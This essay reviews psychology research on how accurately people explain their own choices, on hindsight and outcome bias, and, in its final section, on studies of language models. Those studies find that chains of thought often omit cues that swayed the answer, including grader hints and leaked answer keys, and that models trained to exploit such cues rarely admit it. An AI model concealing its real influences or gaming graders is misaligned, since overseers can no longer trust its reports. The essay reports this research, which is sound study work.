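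Nisbett and Wilson report no such comparison for the stockings or for Maier's cords, but they do describe a fuller test by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file said she was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and then said how the details had influenced each judgement. Observers, who never saw a file, answered general questions, such as how a person's attractiveness would affect how much they liked her.

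| Judgement | Correlation of readers' accounts with observers' guesses | Correlation of readers' accounts with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The observers' accuracy was close to the readers' on all four judgements. On intelligence it was 0.98.

The observers had only their general beliefs about people to go on, so the close agreement suggests that the readers were using the same beliefs. For intelligence, these beliefs happen to be right, since a good academic record does make a person seem clever. Even an accurate explanation may therefore be a reconstruction from general beliefs. For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson propose crediting people with awareness of an influence only if they describe it more accurately than observers can. This is a test of privileged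 access, which is information about oneself that an outsider could not obtain as well with similar effort. Researchers have since tried the same comparison on language models.

A tie between readers and observers does not show that the readers lacked access to their own thinking. When both groups do badly, any access the readers had did not make their answers accurate, but they might have had some and not used it because a familiar theory about people came to mind first. When both do well, the test can't detect access, since a reader with a perfect memory would score no higher than an observer with a correct theory. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that treating similarity between subjects and observers as evidence that subjects lack access confounds the test. They also consider Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective, and think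 that demand characteristics, hints about what the experimenter wants, could account for the new results. Nisbett and Wilson had partly anticipated this, accepting that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

The correlations for the job applicant are also imprecise, because each compares averages for just five details. The standard 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.11 from five points runs from about −0.86 to 0.90. Critics who reanalysed the data concluded that the readers did have access to their own thinking. The agreement between readers and observers is more convincing, because it was high for all four judgements.

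### Explaining something you didn't choose

Experiments that compare groups can show that most explanations in a group are wrong, but not which ones. Two other kinds of evidence concern individuals.

The older kind of evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, speech depends on the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand and sees what is on the opposite side of where the person is looking. An experimenter can therefore show something to the right hemisphere alone, and the patient cannot say what it was.

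In the best-known case, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his colleague Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. In another case, the instruction to walk reached only the right hemisphere. The patient got up and, when asked where he was going, said he was going to get a Coke.

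Psychologists call this confabulation, which means giving a false explanation without intending to deceive. The remark about the chicken shed can't be a report of the cause, because the part of the brain that produced the words had no information about the snow. According to NEJM Clinician, Gazzaniga hypothesises that the left frontal cortex contains an "interpreter", which produces explanations for what happens whether or not they are correct. These cases show that a person can invent an explanation fluently and without noticing, but they don't establish how often people with intact brains do so, because the patients had lost a connection that other people have.

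Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, studied this in ordinary people. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. Three times in the series, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

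Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Even those who had unlimited time and saw relatively dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. Across all the groups, participants detected at most 26% of the swaps, including those they identified in interviews afterwards. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness". They also described such an experiment to the participants who had noticed nothing, and 84% of them believed they would have spotted a swap.

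Some of the reasons people gave could only have come from the photograph in their hands. A participant who had picked a blonde woman but was holding a picture of a dark-haired one might say he chose her for her dark hair. Other reasons clearly came from the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had chosen the woman for her smile. Many reasons, such as that the woman had a nice face, were too vague to assign to either photograph. People in the experiment therefore reconstructed their reasons in some cases and reported them in others.

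Johansson and colleagues then compared the explanations of swapped choices with explanations of genuine ones. Independent raters, who did not know which were which, found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. This means a listener can't rely on confidence or vivid detail to tell a true explanation from an invented one. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading, that people normally confabulate and truthful reports are the exception. The result doesn't require that reading, because true and invented explanations may just sound the same.

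### Did people really miss the swap?

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, said that no experimental programme was then continuing Nisbett and Wilson's research, and presented choice blindness as a way to do so. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have reproduced the effect in a variety of domains. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found a counterpart to the effect, in which people confidently rejected the outcome they wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect action.

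All of this assumes that people who say nothing about a swap have not noticed it. Some evidence already suggested this might be wrong. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10% of the swaps at the time but about 55% when questioned afterwards.

The most direct test of the assumption so far is *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), which reports two computer experiments with eight swaps each. In one, 41 people judged which of two colour photographs had been rated more beautiful. In the other, 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. After a swap, the wrong picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant explained the choice, while a camera measured their pupil size. At the end, the experimenters told participants about the swaps and asked them to pick out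 the swapped pairs from a sheet.

With the colour photographs, participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83% of the rest, and rarely picked a pair that had not been swapped. Ten participants had mentioned no swaps during the experiment. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them. Others had assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

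The result was weaker for faces. Participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, and wrongly picked out about 9% of the other pairs. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed about two thirds of the unmentioned swaps across both experiments, but most of these cases come from the colour photographs. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, which may be one reason for the low detection rates in the original experiment.

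Pupils widen when people are surprised, and participants' pupils widened after a swap whether or not they mentioned the swap. Those who didn't mention it may still have been aware of it. Their pupils could also have reacted to something they didn't consciously notice, although Grassi and colleagues think this unlikely given what people said.

Participants' later reports may overstate what they noticed at the time. In the experiment with faces, 11 of 20 participants mentioned the swaps before the experimenters revealed them. Afterwards, all 22 who answered the question said that they had noticed. Some had probably kept quiet because they took the swaps to be part of the experiment. But hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how well one foresaw something once it is known, could have produced the same increase. Participants might even be able to pick out the right pairs from a sheet without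 having noticed anything at the time. They could look at a pair again, see which picture they prefer, and remember that the other one had appeared on the screen.

Grassi and colleagues have good evidence that people who don't mention a swap have often noticed it, at least when the test is on a computer and the pictures are memorable. They acknowledge that their results may not carry over fully to experiments that use card tricks, where people may be reluctant to accuse the experimenter or may doubt their own memory. Johansson and colleagues let participants sort through the photographs afterwards and still found few detections.

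People who gave reasons for choosing a picture they had actually rejected were making those reasons up, whether the swap had fooled them or they had noticed it and played along. But a participant who noticed the swap still knew which picture he had originally chosen, and could have told the experimenter if the question had invited it.

### What people were asked to report

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to Nisbett and Wilson, also concerns the question that people were answering. It argues that the usual sceptical conclusion about the stockings confuses the process of making a decision with the psychological causes of that process. The position of the stockings was a cause. A shopper could describe every step of her decision correctly, including how each pair felt and when she settled on one, without knowing that she would have chosen differently if the pairs had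 been in another order.

This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't show that people can report what their behaviour depended on. The shopper's choice depended on position, and even a good description of her thought process would leave that out. She could discover it only as an outsider would, by comparing what many shoppers did.

Nisbett and Wilson make a similar distinction. They accept that people know their own sensations, what they are paying attention to and what they intend, and deny only that people can observe the processes that produce their judgements. In one of their examples, an acquaintance said that he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. Nisbett and Wilson accept that something like this can happen, but say that he had described an intermediate result and had not explained how his uncle's name came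 to mind.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon held that such intermediate results make verbal reports useful. In their theory, people can say what they are currently attending to with very little change to their thinking. Someone multiplying 36 by 24 aloud will say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two", and a psychologist can check whether those steps lead to the answer or to a particular mistake. Reports made just after a short task can also be accurate, because some of the information is still in memory. Reports are less accurate when people have to recall their thoughts after a longer delay, or when they are asked about something they never attended to. A person asked "why?" in those circumstances has to work out an answer.

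*Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* treats this dispute as typical of the polarised opinion about introspection. It contrasts Nisbett and Wilson's "most pessimistic view" with Ericsson and Simon's claim that verbal reports are "a rich source of data". The two sides disagree less about the facts than these phrases suggest. Nisbett and Wilson limit their conclusion to questions asked seconds or minutes after the event, and say that people might do better if an experimenter interrupted them during the process or trained them to observe it. And a shopper who thought aloud while handling the stockings would probably not mention their position, because she wouldn't be thinking about it.

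Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but after some choices an interviewer helped the participant describe in detail how he or she had made the choice. With this help, participants detected 80% of the swaps. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right kind of effort. The detection rate is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because to notice a swap, a participant only has to remember which face she chose. A long conversation about the choice would help her remember that even if her account of her reasons was wrong.

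### Stated weights and fitted weights

The strongest recent evidence that people can explain their choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They studied choices in which several features matter at once, such as which home to rent. The standard model gives each option a value:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is how much of a feature the option has, and each w is the weight the person gives to that feature. Suppose one flat is larger than another by one unit but has one more unit of traffic outside. If a person's weights are 0.8 for size and −0.2 for traffic, the larger flat is worth 0.6 more to her, and she will tend to choose it. If her weights were 0.2 and −0.8, it would be worth 0.6 less. A researcher can estimate the weights from many of her choices among flats with different features.

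Participants in the main studies made 100 choices between two homes or two films that differed on nine features. They then said how much weight they had given each feature. Morris and colleagues calculated the weights that best fitted each person's choices and compared them with the stated ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films.

Part of this success was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the studies of homes seemed to have used a single feature and only had to say which. But when Morris and colleagues left out everyone who had done this, the average correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

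People described how they had combined the features much less accurately than they described the weights. Morris and colleagues asked whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as considering only the most important feature. Those who had used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report using it as those who had not, which is better than guessing. Earlier research had assumed that everyone adds up all the weighted features, but that model fitted only 40% of these participants. An accurate account can look mistaken when researchers fit the wrong model to a person's choices.

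Morris and colleagues also improved on the 1977 observer control, in which Nisbett and Bellows gave observers only a general description of the situation. Morris and colleagues showed each observer all the choices that a particular participant had made, and offered them money for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The participants were still more accurate about themselves than the observers were, and more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

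The participants therefore had information that the observers couldn't get from the choices. It might have come from awareness of their decisions as they made them, or from knowing their own tastes beforehand. Someone who has always hated traffic noise, for example, could say how heavily they weigh it before seeing any flats. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson suggested controlling for this by asking people for their weights before they make any choices and checking whether their later answers are more accurate. Advance knowledge would still count as privileged access if observers couldn't match it, but an explanation based on it wouldn't be a report of the decision.

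These results are consistent with the stockings study. Participants in Morris's experiments knew which nine features varied, had to look at them to choose, and were then asked about those same features. They could not answer that they had preferred the option on the right of the screen. People can apparently report quite accurately how much weight they gave to the things they considered, while remaining unaware of other influences.

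### When a report beats a reconstruction

Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to be accurate when the real cause comes easily to mind and seems plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. A reconstruction will also work well under those conditions. A person's own report has an advantage only when she has information that a sensible outsider would lack.

People's explanations of their own behaviour are most likely to tell us something we couldn't have guessed when their reasons are unusual. Nisbett and Wilson's example is a man who loathes strangers who slap him on the back. If he says that this is why he disliked someone, he may be relying on a fact about himself that observers don't know. But someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has told us little more than we could have guessed.

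The cause must also be something she paid attention to, as the renters did with size and traffic. People tend to overlook influences such as the order in which they saw things or the absence of something they expected. Nisbett and Wilson note that we may sense that someone dislikes us from his lack of friendliness, but explain our impression by some small thing he did.

Nisbett and Wilson predict that explanations will become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was there and fill the gaps from their general theories. It also helps to ask before the person learns anything new that could shape the answer. The participants holding the wrong photograph had to explain their choice within seconds, but they already had misleading evidence in front of them.

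Finally, people can report what they were thinking more reliably than what made them think it. A man who slapped a stranger, mistaking him for Tom, can probably report that he thought "that is Tom", provided that the thought did occur to him and he is asked soon enough. Asked what made him think of Tom, he may say it was the stranger's reddish hair, because people often recognise each other by their hair. A friend who knew Tom but had not seen the incident would probably have guessed the hair too, and the cause could just as well have been the stranger's rolling gait.

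## How does knowing the truth distort a description of someone who did not know it?

People who describe what the man took for granted when he slapped a stranger on the back, such as a friend who hears the story or a psychologist who uses it as an example, weren't there and know from the start that the stranger wasn't Tom. Even if the man's own memory is perfect, their descriptions can be wrong, because they may attribute to him something that they know but he didn't at the time.

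### Three early diagnoses

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), called this mistake "the psychologist's fallacy". A psychologist who says that a grey patch looks green to someone is comparing the patch, which he knows to be grey, with a perception of green, but the person he is describing has only the perception. This difference is easy to miss because we usually name a thought after its object. The man in the street was thinking about a stranger, in the sense that the person ahead of him was one. But if we say that he saw a stranger and thought it was Tom, we may wrongly suppose that the idea of a stranger was in his mind.

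In a second form of the fallacy, the psychologist assumes that a mental state is aware of itself in the way that he is aware of it. James warned against "foisting into its own ken matters that are only there for ours". We can see that the man accepted "that is Tom" without considering anyone else, but he may not have been aware of accepting anything or of leaving a question unasked.

In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), the philosopher John Dewey described a related error, the "psychological or historical fallacy", in which people read the result of a process back into the process that produced it. His example is a child who reaches for a candle and gets burned. Psychologists of his time called the sensation of light a stimulus and the reaching a response. But if bright lights have sometimes amused the child, sometimes led to food and sometimes burned him, he has to find out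 what sort of light this one is. Until he does, there is no definite stimulus. After the burn, it is a light that means pain. Dewey points out that if this result had existed at the beginning, the process would have been unnecessary.

We make Dewey's mistake if we say that the stranger's resemblance to Tom misled the man and mean this as a description of his experience. A resemblance is between two people, and until the stranger turned round, the man had only one in mind. He came to see the overcoat and the rolling gait as misleading clues only when he saw the stranger's face.

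The psychologist E. B. Titchener trained observers to describe their sensations and warned them against the "stimulus error", which means describing the object that causes an experience instead of the experience. The man would make this error if we asked what his experience had been like and he said he saw a stranger in a coat like Tom's.

In *The Schema of Introspection*, Titchener (1912) argued that some critics of introspection had made the same error. In the experiments they cited, observers reported letters or figures they had seen very briefly. The critics compared these reports with what had been displayed, found additions, omissions and distortions, and concluded that introspection was unreliable. Titchener replied that a report could be "fantastically wrong" about the letters and still describe the observer's experience accurately. Similarly, if the man insists that he saw Tom's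 crooked nose, the fact that the stranger's nose is straight doesn't refute him, because he may be correctly describing how the stranger looked to him.

Titchener's term assumes that there are inner sensations to describe. Many philosophers now deny this and would say that people who try to observe their own sensations find only the things they are looking at. Hatfield, in *The Stimulus Error and Experimental Design*, notes that experimenters have long been able to ask either how large a distant rod looks or how large it is. The answers differ, but neither has to be wrong. Similarly, if you mistook a stranger for Tom, "a stranger in a coat like Tom's" correctly answers "Who was there?" but not "Who did you take him for?"

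### Readers who knew how the war ended

James, Dewey and Titchener identified these errors by argument. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began to measure how hard it is for people to set aside what they know. In the first experiment of Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), students read a passage of about 150 words about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men but were brave and knew the mountains. The British officers were used to fighting on plains and became cautious only after some sharp defeats.

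One group read just the passage. Four other groups also read a last sentence that stated how the war had ended, and each of these groups got a different ending. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the information in the passage. These are the average estimates from the students who took the test in English:

| Ending | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this ending had occurred |
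|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. Psychologists now call this effect hindsight bias.

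The students in the first experiment might just have been learning from the ending, so Fischhoff changed the question. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and were asked to answer as they would have without knowing it. The average difference was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed how other students, who didn't know the ending, had answered. Those who had read an ending gave it a probability 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who had not. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the 10.8 points in the first experiment.

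Fischhoff's students also rated each fact's relevance to the result from 1 to 7, which bears more directly on descriptions of what someone had in mind. In a group tested in Hebrew, the average rating for the British officers' new caution was 4.28 among students who read no ending, 5.78 among those who read that the British had won, and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. In the second experiment, students who were supposed to ignore a British victory thought they would have seen the importance of this caution anyway. Somebody who knows that the British won might therefore say that an earlier reader overlooked the officers' caution, when that reader had little reason to pick it out from eleven other facts.

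Attempts to replicate the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 people in Brazil, and only a small effect (d = 0.12) when they combined all the comparisons. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online catalogue of replications, lists another failed replication, by Pinto (2024). But the result quoted there is almost word for word the same as the Brazilian one, and both studies looked at symptoms of depression, so they may use the same data.

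The evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond the Gurkha experiments. Roese and Vohs (2012), in a review also called *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers on the subject, with examples from medicine, auditing, labour disputes and sport. But the replications make it doubtful that a short passage about an unfamiliar event will reliably produce a bias as large as the one Fischhoff found.

### Remembering one's own prediction

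People who predicted something before it happened can try to remember their prediction instead of imagining what they would have thought, and a researcher who kept the original predictions can check their memory. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates and said which events they believed had occurred.

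The participants remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Many events they had originally thought very unlikely, or even impossible, did happen, but they remembered having thought this about almost none of them. Price treated shock as a sign that a person had taken something for granted. If people also forget how surprised they were, we should ask about that shock early.

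Learning an outcome can change how people remember the events that led to it, as well as their own predictions. Roese and Vohs describe a study by Carli (1999) in which people read a story about a romantic encounter, which for some of them ended in a rape. A week later, those people misremembered earlier details in ways that fitted the ending, while the others remembered a more typical romantic evening.

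Roese and Vohs separate three beliefs that researchers had often treated as one: "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen". The first is a false memory, the second a belief about the world and the third a belief about one's own ability to predict. There is some experimental evidence that people can hold one of these beliefs without the others, although Roese and Vohs call it sparse. The distinction affects how we describe other people. We could believe that a company was bound to fail and still accept that its investors had no way of knowing. But if we think the failure was foreseeable, we are more likely to say that the investors "just assumed" the company would survive, and to mean it as a criticism.

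### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Even a person who estimates the earlier probabilities correctly may let the result affect his judgment of a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested this by stating the probabilities. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor goes ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies.

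Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and 14 other medical decisions, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They rated this doctor's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, the average difference was 0.70.

Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the outcome ought to count. Seven said it should not and one was unsure, but the seven still gave better ratings to decisions that had turned out well. Four of the eight said they had not taken the outcome into account, but all four had given higher average ratings to the successes. Each student rated only seven pairs of cases, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the four students' denials resemble those of the shoppers, who said the position of the stockings had not affected them.

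The students might have suspected that a doctor whose patient died had missed something. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel, so the outcome couldn't reveal anything about the gambler's reasoning. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

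Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated a doctor's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77).

A much larger share of people in the replication than in the original thought that the outcome should count. Most did, and only 44 said that it probably or definitely should not. These 44 also rated successful decisions higher, by 0.75 points, though the size of the difference is uncertain with so few people. The rest may not have been making a mistake by their own standards. Some may have used "a good decision" to mean one that worked, or thought that the question was about weighing the possible outcomes beforehand, which any sensible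 decision-maker does. Baron and Hershey had tried to deal with this in a later experiment by excluding the quality ratings of anyone who thought the outcome should count. The bias remained but was small, at 2.9 points on a scale 60 points wide.

### The curse of knowledge

Fischhoff's students had little reason to try hard to forget the ending. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), the economists Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber gave people a reason to try. Economists commonly assumed that a well-informed person can work out what a less informed person would think. For example, a seller who knows about a car's hidden fault should be able to predict what a buyer who doesn't know about it will offer.

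In one experiment, one group predicted companies' earnings for a particular year from earlier records. A second group knew the actual earnings and had to estimate the first group's average prediction. The second group also traded assets that paid out according to that average, so they would have done best to ignore what they knew. Their estimates were still biased towards the actual earnings, though trading reduced the bias by about half.

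Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber called the bias the curse of knowledge, because the extra information made people worse at the task. Unlike hindsight bias, it can arise before anything has happened. Even before the slap, someone who knows that the man in the overcoat is a stranger may have trouble imagining how he looks to Tom's friend.

### When the outcome is evidence

Critics of this research can fairly object that an outcome is sometimes evidence of what a person knew or could have known. Suppose half the people who greet a friend from behind have looked carefully and half have only glanced. Those who look carefully are wrong once in 50 greetings, and those who glance are wrong once in 10. In 100 greetings of each kind, we would expect 2 mistakes after a careful look and 10 after a glance. If all we know is that a man greeted a stranger by mistake, the probability that he only glanced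 is 10/12, or about 83%, compared with 50% before we heard about the mistake. It is then reasonable to guess that he didn't look properly.

Baron and Hershey explain that this sort of inference is legitimate when the outcome is evidence about information that the decision-maker had and the judge lacks. If a video shows that the man looked carefully for ten seconds, we learn nothing more from his mistake about how carefully he looked. Baron and Hershey therefore gave their students all the relevant information the doctor had. The students had nothing left to infer about his information, so the outcome should have made no difference to their ratings.

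Fischhoff also accepts that people can learn from outcomes. He imagines a judge who knows of four wars just like the one in the passage, two of which the Gurkhas won. After hearing of another Gurkha victory, the judge should raise his estimate of their chances above 50%. Nobody can say what the true probability of an outcome was in a single historical war, so the first experiment can't show that the students were wrong to change their estimates.

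The two later experiments avoid this problem by asking about people instead of the war. An ending can't change what students who had not read it wrote, however much we learn from it about the Gurkhas. Fischhoff could therefore compare the informed students' answers with those of uninformed ones, and any consistent difference is an error. Most of his endings were also false, since he gave each group a different one. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber similarly compared estimates with the predictions of people who didn't know the earnings.

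Roese and Vohs introduce hindsight bias with a case in which a patient sues her doctor for missing a tumour on an X-ray that looks normal to the unaided eye. A second doctor, who has seen a later X-ray on which the tumour is obvious, testifies that the first should have spotted it. The later image may be good evidence that the tumour was already there, and may help an expert find a faint trace on the earlier one. But a doctor who knows where to look can't easily tell whether he would have found the trace without that help. It would be better to mix the first X-ray with others and show them to doctors who know nothing about the case.

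Roese and Vohs add that timing matters. The second doctor should use the later X-ray to treat the patient, but it is a mistake to use it to decide what the first doctor ought to have known.

### How the knowledge gets in

One possible mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from a number already in mind and adjust it too little. A reader who knows the British won may start from a probability of 100% and work down. Anchoring would explain why the estimates are too high, but not why the officers' caution came to seem more important.

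Fischhoff's preferred explanation was that people immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event, which later researchers call knowledge updating. In their account, learning an outcome strengthens the memories that fit it, while those that don't fit stay inactive. When people then try to work out what they used to think, they mostly recall facts that fit the outcome. This also explains why they don't notice the effect, since it feels like understanding the story. According to Roese and Vohs, such updating contributes more to hindsight bias than failures to retrieve the original judgement.

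People also look for a causal explanation of an outcome, and a good one makes the outcome seem inevitable. A surprising outcome can therefore increase the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Fischhoff compares explaining an event from its outcome to solving a maze backwards, which can hide the wrong turnings someone starting at the entrance might have taken. In the street case, the path back from the slap to the coat and the gait is short and clear, but it leaves out every other person the man saw that morning and didn't take for Tom.

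Outcome bias has a similar explanation, but the evidence for it is less consistent. Baron and Hershey suspected that a patient's death draws attention to the arguments against operating. When doctors had decided on surgery, students did give more weight to arguments that fitted the outcome. Baron and Hershey found no such shift when patients decided for themselves or when the decision was about a diagnostic test. The outcome still affected the ratings in those cases, so attention to arguments can't be the whole explanation.

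### What helps

Fischhoff writes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. His own second experiment had already shown that telling people to ignore the outcome helps little. One could give a language model the same instruction.

Giving people something else to think about works better. Roese and Vohs report that the bias shrinks when people consider other explanations for what happened, which makes sense if the bias comes partly from settling on one explanation. For outcome bias, Aiyer and colleagues cite Sezer and others (2016), who reduced it by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgement. Fischhoff suggests, more tentatively, that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might also work.

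People also remember their earlier answer better, and show less hindsight bias, if they thought about the question more thoroughly before learning the outcome. Many of Baron and Hershey's students saw both versions of a case, remembered their first rating and repeated it whatever the outcome, and 46% of the paired ratings were identical. The gap between ratings after success and failure in the same heart case was larger in the replication, where nobody saw both versions. It was 1.36 points instead of 0.90 when the doctor decided, and 0.86 instead of 0.25 when the patient did. The two groups of participants differed in other ways, so the earlier ratings may not explain the whole difference.

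A written record is more reliable than memory. In another of Roese and Vohs's examples, a hiring manager's superiors found "warning signs" a year after she chose a candidate. If she had noted her reasons at the time, they could have checked whether she had considered those signs. Without a record, they could show the original application to managers who don't know how the employee turned out. They would learn what a competent person would probably have noticed, but not what this manager had in mind when she made the offer.

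## Do a language model's explanations name what changed its answer?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question in two separate conversations, changing only one sentence. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't run a comparable test on a shopper, because she would have remembered the first arrangement of stockings when choosing from a second. The comparison gives researchers good evidence of what changed an individual answer, and they can then check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

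### The cue test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual procedure. The researcher gives the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say A. Then the researcher picks a wrong option, say C, and asks the question again with a cue, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model sticks to A, or switches to B or D, the researcher sets the case aside. If it switches to C, the researcher counts the answer as influenced and checks whether the explanation acknowledges the cue. The score is a simple fraction:

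acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose explanation acknowledges the cue / all influenced answers

Some of these switches would have happened without the cue. Suppose any small change of wording makes a model change its answer on 12 of 100 questions, and a third of those changes are to C by chance. If 24 answers change to C when the professor's opinion is included, about 4 of those changes are not due to the opinion. A model whose explanations were always accurate would then name the cue in only about 20 of the 24 cases, or 83%. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where an answer is much less likely to match the cue by chance. It also uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the cue.

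Most researchers apply the test to chains of thought, but some apply it to explanations the model gives after answering. The two sets of results need separate treatment because a model produces a chain of thought while working out its answer, and the prompt rarely asks it to list its influences, whereas "why did you say that?" is a request for causes.

### What chains of thought leave out

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, they either attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the examples in the prompt so that the answers followed a pattern. The models' answers changed accordingly, but the reason never appeared in their chains of thought.

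Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought by default. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of them with six kinds of cue. By Young's account, when a cue influenced the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged it 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the cue tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. When models learned to exploit cues through reinforcement learning, their chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

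Young used the same six kinds of cue on 12 open-weight reasoning models. They answered 498 questions, and the cues influenced 10,276 of their answers. The chains of thought acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models running from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not consistently more forthcoming. The type of cue made a big difference:

| What the cue claimed about the wrong answer | Influenced answers | Chains of thought that acknowledged it |
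|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question listed it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The sixth cue was that the wrong answer always came first, much as one pair of stockings lay on the far right of Nisbett and Wilson's table. It influenced few answers, and Young left it out of this comparison. Young suggests that training may discourage models from admitting that they deferred to an expert, while encouraging them to flag anything that looks like cheating.

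Measured acknowledgement rates depend on the test and the scoring method as well as the model. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Scoring Young's cases a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), examines this disagreement.

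Models also seem to acknowledge helpful hints less often than harmful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged a correct equation more than 80% of the time, but the rate for a bare correct answer was often below 10%, even though the answer made them more accurate. A model that uses an equation will probably include it in its working, but it can use a bare answer without mentioning it.

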